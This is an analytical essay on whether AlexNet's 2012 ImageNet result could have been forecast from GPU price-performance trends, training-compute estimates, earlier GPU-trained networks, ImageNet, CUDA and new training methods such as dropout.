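A real forecaster would have worked in the other direction. Suppose that in November 2006 someone took the price of the 8800 GTX, assumed the right training compute and utilisation, and asked when $1,000 would buy AlexNet in a week. The network needed 4.3 times more speed per dollar than the 8800 GTX offered, which is 2.1 doublings. The answer depends on the doubling time:

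- 1.6 years (Nordhaus): early 2010
- 2.0 years (Moore's law): early 2011
- 2.3 years (the slower figure from Sandberg and Bostrom): late 2011
- 2.5 years (Epoch AI, published much later): early 2012

This forecast assumes that the forecaster knew in 2006 how much computation a network that nobody had designed yet would need. Given that assumption, it looks good, and its last date is within a year of the contest.

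### What a wrong guess does to the date

At 2.5 years per doubling, a tenfold error in the estimated training compute moves the forecast date by 2.5 × log₂ 10, or 8.3 years. In November 2006, a forecaster whose estimate was ten times too high would have expected the one-week run to become affordable in 2020, and one whose estimate was ten times too low would have thought it had been affordable since 2003, four years before CUDA existed.

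Errors of this size were easy to make. The table shows how far some plausible changes would move the date.

| Different assumption | Effect on the computation or speed needed | Shift in the date |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of $10,000 | 10 times less speed per dollar | 8.3 years earlier |
| tanh in place of max(0, x) | 6 times more computation | 6.5 years later |
| Average of five networks instead of one | 5 times more computation | 5.8 years later |
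| Utilisation of 10% instead of 31% | 3.1 times more speed per dollar | 4.1 years later |
| No dropout | Half the computation | 2.5 years earlier |

Krizhevsky and colleagues measured the sixfold difference used in the tanh entry on a small network, and it may not hold for a large one. But a forecaster in 2006 would have had no particular reason to expect any such speedup. The dropout entry also needs a qualification, because without dropout the network would have taken less computation to train but would have overfitted. AlexNet also used more computation than its accuracy required, since later designs matched it with far less.

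The fifth-of-a-trillion details of GPU pricing matter little next to this.

Rating the 8800 GTX at 518 billion FLOP/s instead of 346 billion brings the date forward by only 1.5 years. Changing the doubling time from 2.0 to 2.5 years has an even smaller effect, shifting the date by about one year, because the one-week run was only 2.1 doublings away in 2006.

A forecaster usually makes several errors at once. Suppose the typical error is a factor of ten for the training compute and a factor of three each for the budget and the utilisation. If the errors are independent, the combined error in doublings is √(3.3² + 1.6² + 1.6²), or about four, which is ten years on the price curve. A forecaster using the curve can narrow this error only if someone has already trained similar networks and published their size and training time.

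The date also depends on which result the forecaster was trying to predict. Training a single network with an error of 18.2% took one run of 4.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The 16.4% entry took five such runs. The winning entry, with an error of 15.3%, took even more because it added two networks that were first trained on 15 million images. One pass through those images takes about as much computation as twelve passes through the contest's images.

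### What the price curve leaves out

Price-performance counts only arithmetic, but a network also has to fit in GPU memory. AlexNet took up about 2 GB on each of Krizhevsky's two cards. To hold 4 GB in total, a laboratory would have needed six 8800 GTXs for $3,600, at least four GTX 280s for $2,600 or three GTX 480s for about $1,500. $1,000 did not buy enough memory until manufacturers sold the GTX 580 with 3 GB, and even then it may have fallen slightly short.

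Memory was a less strict limit than this suggests. The network's 60 million weights took up 240 MB, and training needed two more numbers for each weight (its latest correction and a running average of earlier ones), for a total of 720 MB. Most of the remaining memory held intermediate results for the 128 images in a batch, so a smaller batch would have saved space, though it would probably have slowed training. A laboratory could also have trained a smaller network, such as the single-card version, which did only slightly worse.

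The price of six cards does not reflect how hard it would have been to spread the network over them. Even with two cards, Krizhevsky and colleagues relied on the cards' ability to read and write each other's memory directly. Memory has also grown more slowly than speed. In the data-centre cards that Del Sozzo and colleagues studied, memory doubled every 3.3 years, about half as fast as arithmetic speed. A forecaster who tracked only FLOP/s would have tended to expect large networks too early.

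Programming was a second obstacle. Epoch AI left out cards from before 2006 partly because they are hardly comparable with later ones. Before CUDA appeared in 2007, a programmer had to express a calculation as a drawing task. *Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit GPU* traces this approach to the programmable steps Nvidia introduced for handling the corners of shapes in 2001 and for colouring pixels in 2002, after which some scientists began to use the chips for work other than graphics.

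Those cards were also slower than the formula implies. A card from Nvidia's 2004 GeForce 6 series peaked at 108 billion FLOP/s. Even at 31% utilisation, two of them would have taken 80 days to train AlexNet, while the formula gives one month for September 2004. A laboratory could not realistically have attempted the one-month run until 2007.

Utilisation is the least certain of these inputs. In a 2017 study of hardware prices, AI Impacts guessed that actual speed stays at a roughly constant fraction of the theoretical peak. If so, the trend is unaffected, but anyone calculating a date still needs to know the fraction. Krizhevsky reached 31% with a program he had written himself and already used on smaller networks, and nobody could download such a program in 2006.

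It is hard to tell whether the older cards could have reached 31% utilisation. Keckler's slides show that the two earlier chip generations lacked the shared cache memory of the GTX 480 and GTX 580 and had less fast memory next to the cores, so a programmer would have had to manage data more carefully. But the 8800 GTX could fetch about twice as many bytes from its main memory per FLOP as the GTX 580, so its cores were less likely to sit idle. If the older card had reached only half the utilisation, the one-month run would have taken two months.

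### How much capacity was going unused?

AlexNet used two GTX 580 cards, though its makers could in principle have bought many more. Epoch AI estimated the largest training run possible in 2012 with that card and unlimited spending. It used a simulator that estimates how fast a large group of GPUs can train a network when they must constantly exchange data as well as calculate. Epoch AI entered the card's specifications, allowed three months for training, and looked for the largest run that would keep the cards working at 80% or more of their best achievable rate.

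The answer was 10²⁶ FLOP, about 200 million times AlexNet's training compute. Epoch AI compares it to the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. A training run of that size would have taken about 16 million cards, or roughly $5 billion at $300 each. The simulator's best arrangement has 1,024 groups of cards working on different data. Each group divides the network into 32 successive stages and splits each stage's arithmetic among 512 cards, so the whole arrangement uses 16.8 million cards.

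Nobody could have organised this in 2012. At 244 watts each, 16 million cards would draw about 3.9 gigawatts, as much as several large power stations produce, and Nvidia probably could not have supplied so many. Epoch AI also had to guess some of the card's properties, including communication delays and an effective utilisation of 85%, far above the 31% that Krizhevsky achieved. The simulator's rules for how a network's size and data should grow with computation come from later research. The figure is best read as an upper limit set by the chips.

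A much smaller example is more relevant to the forecast. In November 2006, fifty 8800 GTXs cost $30,000, well within an ordinary research grant. At 31% utilisation, they could have done as much computation in a day as AlexNet's whole training run needed. A laboratory would still have had to wait for CUDA and find a way to keep fifty cards busy, for instance by training many networks with different settings at once.

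The period therefore fits the definition of a hardware overhang, in which the computation a method needs is already cheap but nobody yet uses it for that method. The overhang's length depends on the run time allowed and whether memory is considered. AlexNet came two and a half years after $1,000 first bought enough speed for a one-week run and almost six years after it bought enough for a one-month run. If a $1,000 card must also have enough memory, the gap shrinks to less than two years.

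There was no dataset of this scale to train on until the ImageNet contest started in 2010, the year the GTX 480 came out. With three of these cards, for about $1,500, a team could in principle have trained an AlexNet for the first contest, though with little time for trial runs, and could have tried again in 2011. A forecaster with a good price curve would have known by then that the computation was affordable, but would still have needed evidence that a large network was worth the money.

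## What had earlier GPU-trained networks shown by mid-2012?

Researchers had been training neural networks on graphics chips for more than six years before AlexNet, and from 2010 these networks broke records on a series of image benchmarks. The results were published, so an outsider could have checked them for evidence that a large network was worth the money. But the benchmarks used handwritten digits, toys, road signs and photographs about the size of a desktop icon. Predicting AlexNet from these results required assuming that the same method would work on full-size photographs of a thousand kinds of object.

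### Faster training

Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2006), in *Using GPUs for machine learning algorithms*, reported that a two-layer, fully connected network ran more than three times faster on a graphics chip than on a 3 GHz Pentium 4, a common desktop processor of the time. Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006), in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, used a graphics chip to run convolutional networks about four times faster. They copied the overlapping patches of an image into one large matrix, so that a single matrix multiplication applied every filter to every patch. They tested the networks on digits and 94 classes of Latin characters, according to OpenGenus' *high performance cnn for document processing*.

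A fourfold speed-up, achieved before CUDA existed, shortens a month's training to a week, which is useful but not dramatic. Three years later the gains were much larger. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), Raina, Madhavan and Ng used CUDA and a single GTX 280 to train deep belief networks, which learn one layer at a time from unlabelled images. Training ran 13 times as fast as on a dual-core processor for the smallest network and 73 times as fast for the largest, because large matrices use more of the chip at once. Training a network with 45 million weights on a million image patches took 29 minutes instead of 35 hours.

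Three years before AlexNet, the Stanford team could train a four-layer network with about 100 million weights, more than AlexNet has, in around a day on a $650 card. The largest of the four earlier deep belief networks they list for comparison had 3.8 million weights. However, Raina and colleagues measured only running time and did not test whether the larger networks recognised anything better. Their paper was therefore good evidence that large networks had become affordable, but it gave almost no evidence that they were useful.

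The timings also bear on the price curve, because they help show whether older cards could have reached AlexNet's 31% utilisation. In this kind of training, each patch requires five matrix calculations at two FLOP per weight, so training 45 million weights on a million patches takes 10 × 45 million × 1 million, or 4.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The GTX 280 did this in 1,726 seconds, a rate of 2.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, or 42% of its peak. The older card could therefore be used efficiently, at least for large fully connected layers.

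Cheaper chips explain only part of the rise from a fourfold to a seventyfold speed-up. The peak speed of Nvidia's cards grew about sixfold between the GeForce 6 series of 2004 and the GTX 280 of 2008, but CPUs improved too. CUDA also let programmers use more of the chip, and bigger networks were better suited to GPUs. A forecaster who tracked only FLOP/s per dollar would have missed these last two factors.

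Scherer and Behnke (2009), in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, sped up the training of convolutional networks by two orders of magnitude. They wrote that these networks performed best on low-resolution tasks such as recognizing handwritten characters, and that the speed-up made it possible to apply them to large sets of high-resolution natural images, the kind of data used in the 2012 ImageNet breakthrough.

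### Records on small images

*Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) reported an error rate of 0.35% on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, 10,000 of them reserved for testing. The best earlier method had reached 0.39%. The network, developed at the Swiss AI institute IDSIA, was deliberately simple, with six fully connected layers, 12 million weights and no convolution. Training took 114.5 hours on a GTX 280 GPU, which was about 40 times faster than an ordinary processor. To keep the network from memorising the digits, the researchers stretched and rotated every training image differently on each pass.

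The record itself was thin, since 0.35% and 0.39% are 35 and 39 wrong digits out of 10,000, and a difference of four could be luck. The comparison between their own networks is more interesting for a forecaster. Networks with 1.3, 3.3, 6.7 and 12.1 million weights had errors of 0.49%, 0.46%, 0.41% and 0.35%, so each doubling of the weights removed about a tenth of the errors. (A fifth network, with nine equal layers and 8.9 million weights, did worse than this pattern suggests, at 0.44%.)

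Cireşan and colleagues wrote that hardware progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software", and that computing power per euro grew by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade. That is a doubling every 1.0 to 1.5 years, faster than any of the GPU price-performance trends. A reader who believed them would have expected large networks to become cheap very soon.

In January 2011 the group moved on to harder images. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, trained convolutional networks on GTX 480 and GTX 580 cards, 10 to 60 times faster than on a processor. They tested them on two benchmarks besides MNIST:

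- **NORB**, photographs of toys in five categories. The error was 2.53%, compared with 2.87% before, and the earlier record also belonged to a neural network running on GPUs.
- **CIFAR-10**, 60,000 colour photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cats and trucks, each only 32 × 32 pixels. The error was 19.51%, compared with 20.40% before.

CIFAR-10 was the most similar of these benchmarks to ImageNet, and making networks larger helped much less on it. Tripling the number of filters per layer, from 100 to 300, took about seven times more computation and lowered the error from 20.26% to 19.51%. Using 400 filters brought no further gain. Randomly shifting the training images by a few pixels lowered the error far more, from 28.87% to 20.26%. The MNIST results in 2010 had shown networks improving with more computation, but the CIFAR-10 results a year later gave reason to doubt that pattern.

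The CIFAR-10 record did not last either. Adam Coates and colleagues at Stanford had set the earlier record, a 20.40% error rate, using a single layer of learned features. Later in 2011, Coates and Andrew Ng retook the record with another shallow method, which had an error rate of 18.50%. For the second half of that year, deep networks trained on GPUs were not the most accurate method even for sorting small photographs into ten categories.

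### Committees and contests

The IDSIA group made its next gains largely by training several networks and averaging their outputs, as AlexNet's makers later did. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) used this method to lower the MNIST error rate to 0.31%. They noted that nobody outside their group had improved substantially on 0.4% in seven years.

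The IDSIA group's best-known win was in a contest for recognising German traffic signs, held at a neural-network conference in San Jose in 2011. After the deadline, the organisers disclosed that people had an error rate of 1.19% on the same test images. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) describes the group's entry as the first system to beat humans at visual pattern recognition in a controlled competition. Jürgen Schmidhuber wrote the paper and led the group, so its wording is not neutral, but even he limits the claim of rivalling humans to "important limited visual domains". In 2012 the group also won a contest in tracing the outlines of nerve cells in microscope images.

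*Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, February 2012) collected the results. On traffic signs, 25 networks trained in 37 hours on four GPUs reached an error of 0.54%, less than half the human rate and a third of the next best program's. On MNIST, 35 networks reached 0.23%, close to the estimated human error of 0.2%. On CIFAR-10, eight networks reached 11.21%, more than seven points lower than the shallow method's error.

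The traffic signs were easier to classify than one might expect of photographs taken in the street. Each picture came with the sign's location marked, and the team cropped the picture to that area before giving it to the network. The signs are also flat and designed to be easy to tell apart.

The team trained a network on 938,679 handwritten Chinese characters in 3,755 classes, with only about 250 examples of each. Its error was 6.5%, compared with 10.01% for the best earlier method. This result gets less attention, but it most resembles ImageNet in scale. All earlier methods on this dataset had first extracted hand-designed features, while the network worked directly from the pixels. One pass through the training images took 3.4 hours on a GPU, and the team estimated that training would have taken more than a year without their GPU program.

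### Speech recognition

In speech recognition, neural networks had already beaten a mature method on a large practical task. *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) described work at Microsoft on transcribing telephone calls. The two main parts of the standard system at the time were a hidden Markov model, which described how speech sounds follow one another, and a Gaussian mixture (a set of bell-shaped curves), which estimated how well each short slice of sound fitted each possible speech sound. The team replaced the Gaussian mixture with a deep neural network, and the share of words transcribed wrongly fell from 27.4% to 18.5%.

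That is a fall of about a third in one step, in a field where specialists had tuned the older method for years. Unlike digits and toys, ordinary phone calls were not an artificially simple test. Yu, Seide and Li presented the work under the same title in 2012 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, where researchers outside speech recognition could also notice it.

The speech result has two weaknesses as evidence about ImageNet. First, the network replaced only one part of a system that kept its hidden Markov model, while a network for ImageNet would have to replace everything from the pixels to the final answer. Second, the speech networks were first trained without labels, as Raina and colleagues' networks had been, and AlexNet's makers skipped that stage. A forecaster could have learned from speech that deep networks were about to win elsewhere and still have predicted the wrong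 kind of network.

### Google's 16,000 processor cores

The most prominent neural-network project of early 2012 seemed to show that networks could learn from images without GPUs or labels. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network with a billion weights on 10 million unlabeled still frames from YouTube videos, using 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores for three days. The network learned to compress each frame and then reconstruct it. In the process, one of its units became a fairly good detector of human faces (81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face"). Other units responded to cats and human bodies.

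Le and colleagues then trained the network further on labelled ImageNet photographs. They used the full collection, with about 22,000 categories, not the contest's 1,000. Here are their results, as the share of images for which the single best answer was correct:

| | 10,000 categories | 22,000 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result | 16.7% | 9.3% |
| Network trained on labels only | 16.1% | 13.6% |
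| Network trained without labels first, then with them | 19.2% | 15.8% |

Educating Silicon's *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*, a blog post written by a Google employee the week the paper was presented at ICML, credits the result to "throwing more computation at the problem". This is the right lesson for someone predicting AlexNet, but the paper could easily mislead them about the amount and kind of computation.

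Cireşan and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to 60 times for a GPU over a CPU. If their comparison program ran on one core, the 16,000 cores in Google's cluster did the work of about 270 GPUs, and its three-day run was equivalent to some 800 GPU-days, compared with 11 for AlexNet. Anyone who assumed that ImageNet required a cluster like Google's would then have overestimated the computation by a factor of 73, which is 6.2 doublings, or about 15 years at 2.5 years per doubling. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* describes the two approaches as "scaling out" across many machines and "scaling up" with GPUs. In June 2012 Google, the company with the most computers, had chosen to scale out, and an outsider might reasonably have assumed that this was the better approach.

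The middle row of the table gave a better hint, though not a clear one. On 22,000 categories, a network that started from random weights and learned only from labelled images beat the best earlier result by 4.3 points, two thirds of the full gain, so learning without labels was helpful but not essential. On 10,000 categories, however, the same kind of network did slightly worse than hand-designed features.

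### The Toronto networks of July 2012

Krizhevsky's smaller networks appeared in print on 3 July 2012, almost three months before contest entries closed, in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012). The paper introduced dropout and reported tests of it on speech, text, digits and photographs. On CIFAR-10, a network with three convolutional layers had an error of 16.6%, or 15.6% with dropout. The best previously published error without altered copies of the training images was 18.5%. Training took about 90 minutes on a single GTX 580 using Krizhevsky's program cuda-convnet, which anyone could download.

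Hinton and colleagues also tested a network on ImageNet, using the photographs from the 2010 contest. They report top-1 error, which is much higher than top-5 error:

- 2010 contest winner, an average of six models: 47.2%
- Best published result, with hand-designed features: 45.7%
- One network without dropout: 48.6%
- One network with dropout: 42.4%

The last of these took four days on one GTX 580. So by early July a public paper contained a GPU-trained convolutional network that beat every published method on ImageNet's thousand categories by 3.3 percentage points. Krizhevsky and colleagues later reported a 37.5% error rate for AlexNet on the same photographs, a lead of 8.2 points, so the July network had already achieved 40% of that improvement. For anyone who read the July paper closely, it largely settled before the contest whether networks could cope with ImageNet. The result was easy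 to miss because ImageNet was one of several tests in a paper about a way to reduce overfitting.

### How far was it from small images to ImageNet?

The table uses one network from each project to show how far a forecaster had to extrapolate before July. Image size is the number of input values, which is one per pixel for grey images and three per pixel for colour.

| Network | Values per image | Categories | Training images | Training compute (FLOP) |
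|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDSIA, MNIST (2010) | 784 | 10 | 60,000 | about 1 × 10¹⁶ |
| IDSIA, CIFAR-10 (2011) | 3,072 | 10 | 50,000 | about 1 × 10¹⁶ |
| IDSIA, Chinese characters (February 2012) | 2,304 | 3,755 | 938,679 | about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| Toronto, CIFAR-10 (July 2012) | 3,072 | 10 | 50,000 | about 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Toronto, ImageNet 2010 (July 2012) | 150,528 | 1,000 | about 1.3 million | about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ |
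| AlexNet (September 2012) | 150,528 | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 4.6 × 10¹⁷ |

The compute figures for the earlier networks are estimates from three kinds of evidence.

Cireşan and colleagues counted more than 10¹⁵ weight updates for their MNIST network, at up to 5 billion a second. Each update takes about six FLOP, so 114.5 hours at the top rate would come to 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

The three convolutional layers of the 2011 CIFAR-10 network need 7.3, 51.8 and 3.2 million multiplications per image, if every filter takes input from all the outputs of the previous layer. Including the small fully connected layers, the network needs 125 million FLOP to classify an image and 375 million to train on it. The training schedule suggests about 500 passes over the 50,000 images, for a total of 9.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. By the same method, the Chinese-character network needs 450 million FLOP per training image. The team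 says it trained the network for "a few days", and five days at 3.4 hours per pass would allow 35 passes.

The figures for the Toronto networks assume 90 minutes or four days of training on one GTX 580 running at AlexNet's 31% utilisation.

These estimates could each be wrong by a factor of two or so, but the differences between the columns are much larger than that. The Chinese character set had almost four times as many categories as ImageNet and 73% as many training images. The big changes were in the images themselves. An ImageNet photograph supplied 65 times more values than a character, and the object in it could be any size, at any angle, partly hidden and surrounded by other things, while a character is always a few dark strokes in the middle of a plain background. The table doesn't measure this difference in variety, which computer vision researchers cared about most.

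Training compute rose about 31-fold from the Chinese-character network to AlexNet. If GPU price-performance doubled every 2.5 years, it would take more than 12 years to improve that much. The increase in training compute took about seven months, and cheaper hardware contributed nothing to it, because the GTX 580 had been on sale since 2010 and the IDSIA group already owned two.

Most of the difference came from programming. The Chinese-character network needed 4.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP and 3.4 hours per pass, so it ran at 3.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, or about 2% of a GTX 580's peak. AlexNet ran at 9.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s on two cards, 28 times faster. The second card accounts for a factor of two, and better use of each card accounts for a factor of 14. A likely reason is that the IDSIA program adjusted the weights after every image, so the card had to fetch them from memory repeatedly and did very little arithmetic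 each time. Krizhevsky's program processed 128 images per adjustment. Nobody could have forecast the 14-fold gain from card prices, though someone who compared the published training times with the cards' peak speeds could have noticed that there was room for it.

### A run of wins, or a run of easy tasks?

Experts who discounted these results had reasonable grounds. The images were small, tidy and usually centred on one object. On CIFAR-10, which had real photographs but only ten categories, the best single network still misclassified about one image in six, and a shallow method had held the record for months. Nearly all the wins in vision came from one laboratory, which chose its own benchmarks except in the contests. A Google team that trained a network on large ImageNet photographs with labels alone needed a large cluster of machines to roughly match hand-designed features on 10,000 categories.

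But the wins covered very different problems and were getting larger. In 2010 and January 2011, single networks cut the best earlier error by only 4% to 12%. The table shows later results on the main tasks. For telephone speech, the baseline is a standard system that went through each recording once, which was not necessarily the best available. For the other six tasks, the baseline is the best result from outside the team.

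| Task | Comparison error | Network error | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone speech | 27.4% | 18.5% | 32% |
| MNIST digits | 0.39% | 0.23% | 41% |
| Chinese characters, scanned | 10.01% | 6.5% | 35% |
| Chinese characters, from pen movements | 7.61% | 5.61% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 18.50% | 11.21% | 39% |
| Traffic signs | 1.69% | 0.54% | 68% |
| NORB toys, with cluttered backgrounds | 5.00% | 2.70% | 46% |

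The median reduction in error is 39%. Someone in February 2012 who assumed that a committee of networks would cut ImageNet's 2011 winning error of 25.8% by the same proportion would have forecast 25.8 × 0.61, or 15.7%. Extrapolating from the contest's past scores would have given about 23.5%. AlexNet's error was 16.4% with the contest's images and 15.3% with extra data.

The method is too crude to expect so close a match. The lowest and highest values in the table would have given forecasts of 19.1% and 8.3%, and the table probably omits some failures, because teams rarely write papers about benchmarks on which their networks lost. The forecast also assumes that someone would train a committee on ImageNet. The July paper would have led a careful forecaster to expect a smaller improvement, because its single network removed only 7% of the best earlier top-1 error. But a forecast based on any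 of the seven rows would have predicted a fall in error well outside ImageNet's earlier trend.

Discounting these results was therefore reasonable caution about the date, but it did not justify dismissing the method. By February 2012, an outsider with no stake in hand-designed features should probably have put the chance that GPU-trained networks would win at ImageNet within a few years above 50%. Results on Chinese characters had answered the objection about the number of categories, and results on speech had answered the objection about artificial tasks. It was still unclear whether the networks would work on large, messy photographs, but anyone with a $500 GPU, the public images and a spare week could have tested that.

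## What besides cheap computation was needed?

Besides $500 graphics cards, AlexNet needed a million labelled photographs, a practical way to program the cards, and training methods that kept a large network from memorising its images. Different people produced these, and most of them were not trying to build anything like AlexNet. Somebody then had to decide to combine them. Only the price of computation followed a trend, so a forecaster would have needed another way to estimate when the rest would be in place.

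### Labelled photographs

Fei-Fei Li, who led the ImageNet project, had the idea for it in 2006 and began work at Princeton in January 2007. As a doctoral student she had built a smaller collection, Caltech 101, with 9,000 images in 101 categories, and found that vision programs did better with larger and more varied training data. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes how she chose a far larger scale for ImageNet. A vision scientist had estimated that the average person recognises about 30,000 kinds of object. Li took her categories from WordNet, a database of English words, and kept the roughly 22,000 that name countable things.

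The obstacle to building ImageNet was labour. Li planned to have undergraduates check pictures found through Google's image search, but she and her student Jia Deng calculated that this would take more than 18 years. Amazon had recently launched Mechanical Turk, a website where people around the world do small tasks for pay. Using it cut the time to two years, with three people looking at each image.

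Nobody could have extrapolated ImageNet's size from earlier image collections. NORB and CIFAR-10 had tens of thousands of images, and LabelMe, one of the largest, had hundreds of thousands. ImageNet had 14 million, about 1,500 times as many as Caltech 101, or more than ten doublings in one step. Asking people close to the project would not have helped either. A mentor told Li in 2007 that she had taken the idea "way too far", and she later called it a "high-risk move", according to VentureBeat's *10 years on, AI pioneers Hinton, LeCun, Li say deep learning revolution*. In 2009 a leading vision conference accepted the ImageNet paper, but only as a poster. After the 2011 contest, Li began to wonder whether the project had failed.

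ImageNet was public for three years before AlexNet, so a forecaster working in 2010 or later did not have to predict its creation. The open question was whether a million labelled images would be enough. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that 1.2 million could train networks too big to fit on one GPU, so with their precautions against overfitting, the card's memory limited network size before the amount of data did. In an epilogue written five years later, they called the dataset the "essential missing ingredient". That slightly overstates its role, since ImageNet came out less than a year before $1,000 could first buy enough speed for a one-week training run.

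The contest also mattered because it let an unfashionable method win without persuading anyone first. The ImageNet organisers scored only the answers, whereas reviewers could reject LeCun's paper for its approach. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, argue that benchmarking, the practice of judging programs by their scores on a shared test, set the stage for deep learning. They trace benchmarking to a change that began in the 1980s in how AI researchers understood scientific progress.

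### Programmable graphics chips

Nvidia announced CUDA in 2006 and released it in 2007. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, hoped that scientists would use it for work such as weather simulation and oil exploration, and was not thinking of neural networks. A technically minded observer might have expected something like CUDA, since graphics chips had been getting more programmable since 2001. It was harder to predict whether Nvidia would keep paying for it. Investors disliked the expense, and the share price fell by 70% by the end of 2008, although that year's market crash must have caused part of the fall.

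Total CUDA downloads were a misleading indicator because neural networks needed only a few skilled users, whose work the total didn't reflect. Understanding AI quotes an account by the journalist Steven Witt that downloads peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years. During those years, the Toronto and IDSIA groups were using CUDA to train their record-breaking networks. In 2009 Hinton told an audience of about a thousand machine-learning researchers to buy Nvidia cards, then asked Nvidia for a free one, and the company refused.

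CUDA also left most of the programming to its users. Krizhevsky had already written his program cuda-convnet for the small CIFAR-10 photographs, and he extended it to run on several GPUs for ImageNet. Hsu credits him with an unusual ability to get the most out of a GPU. The program's 14-fold advantage per card over the IDSIA program suggests how much his skill contributed. That advantage equals 3.8 doublings of price-performance, or more than nine years of hardware progress at 2.5 years per doubling.

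### Training methods

AlexNet combined old techniques with a few new ones. The table lists the main methods Krizhevsky and colleagues describe, with the earlier work they cite and the effects they measured.

| Method | Earlier work | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random crops and mirror images | 2003 | Without it, severe overfitting and a much smaller network |
| max(0, x) | 2010 | Six times faster training, in a small network |
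| Normalising brightness | Similar method in 2009 | 1.4 points of top-1 error, 1.2 of top-5 |
| Using two GPUs for a wider network | – | 1.7 points of top-1 error, 1.2 of top-5 |
| Overlapping pooling | – | 0.4 points of top-1 error, 0.3 of top-5 |
| Random changes of colour | – | More than 1 point of top-1 error |
| Averaging the answers for ten crops of a test image | – | 1.5 points of top-1 error, 1.3 of top-5 |
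| Dropout | July 2012 | Without it, severe overfitting; with it, about twice as many training steps |

Brightness normalisation reduces a unit's output when other filters respond strongly at the same spot in the image. Pooling condenses a small neighbourhood of outputs into one number, and in AlexNet adjacent neighbourhoods overlap. The colour changes imitate differences in lighting, which do not alter what an object is.

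Four of the methods have measured effects on top-5 error, which total 1.2 + 1.2 + 0.3 + 1.3 = 4.0 points. On the 2010 contest's photographs, AlexNet's top-5 error was 17.0%, and the best published error for hand-designed features was 25.7%. If the four effects add up, which is only roughly true, AlexNet would have had an error of about 21% without them and would still have beaten the best hand-designed features by more than four points. The four methods therefore explain only part of its lead.

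The other methods made it possible to train so large a network. Krizhevsky and colleagues rank the features of their design by importance and put the function max(0, x) first. They write that they could not have experimented with networks this large using the older functions. The random crops took no GPU time because the CPU prepared them while the GPUs worked on the previous batch. The clearest evidence for dropout is the Toronto group's July network, which beat the best hand-designed system only when it used dropout.

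Of these decisive methods, only dropout was new in 2012. Nobody could have predicted it specifically, but a forecaster might have allowed for better methods in general. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, quote a 2013 survey by Katja Grace of fields such as chess and physics simulation, where gains from better algorithms had been 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. They also cite tests of commercial optimisation software, which became twice as fast every 13 months over 21 years on unchanged hardware. (The head of a company that sells such software designed the tests.)

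If methods improve as fast as hardware, the cost of a given result halves twice as often, and the wait for it is half as long as a forecast from hardware prices alone would give. Grace's survey came too late to use in a hindcast, but many of the older results it drew on were available in time. A forecaster would still have had difficulty choosing a rate of improvement for neural networks on photographs, because nobody had measured one.

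### People willing to try

Neural networks were out of fashion. An article in Understanding AI describes an AI course its author took at Princeton in autumn 2008, which left the impression that neural networks were a backwater. Li's team was assembling ImageNet in the same building at the time. Even Li thought of neural networks as "a dusty artifact" until she saw AlexNet's score.

In 2011 Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher, doubted that neural networks could compete with hand-designed features. He told Hinton that convincing the field would take results on the real-world datasets it used. Vision researchers regarded MNIST and CIFAR-10 as toy datasets, so further records on them would have changed few minds. Malik says Hinton took the advice seriously, and he likes to think the conversation helped inspire AlexNet.

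Inside the laboratory, Sutskever pushed for the work on ImageNet. He believed that networks would keep improving with more data, and ImageNet supplied it. He has said that his conviction came from seeing a ten-layer network learn without first being trained on unlabelled data. In 2011 he persuaded Krizhevsky, who already had a fast program for small photographs, to try ImageNet. Hinton later told Hsu that Sutskever "thought we should do it" and Krizhevsky "made it work".

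Earlier work on speech recognition had given their laboratory reason for confidence. In an interview published by the University of Edinburgh, Hinton recalled that in 2009 two other students, George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed, had shown that neural networks could outperform the existing method for the first stage of speech recognition. The networks were only slightly better, but the existing method had taken a long time to develop. An outsider could have taken this as encouraging evidence for neural networks, but could not have told from it when someone would try them on ImageNet.

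Other groups could have tried first. The IDSIA team, for example, had GPUs, its own convolutional-network program and a record of winning contests, but no team entered a deep network in the first two ImageNet contests. When so few groups are capable of something, the date depends heavily on what each happens to choose. Suppose three groups could have built a serious entry and each had a 20% chance of doing so in a given year. The chance of at least one trying would be 1 − 0.8³, or 49% a year, and the chance of none trying for two years running would be 26%. These probabilities are only illustrative, but with odds like these a forecaster could be right about hardware, data and methods and still miss the date by two or three years.

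### Better methods would have made older hardware sufficient

AlexNet's training compute of 4.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP depended on what people knew in 2012 as well as on the difficulty of the task. To measure how far later knowledge reduced that figure, Hernandez and Brown retrained well-known networks and counted the FLOP each needed to match their own version of AlexNet, which reached 79.1% top-5 accuracy. Its 20.9% error was slightly higher than the original's but still well below that of any contest entry that used hand-designed features.

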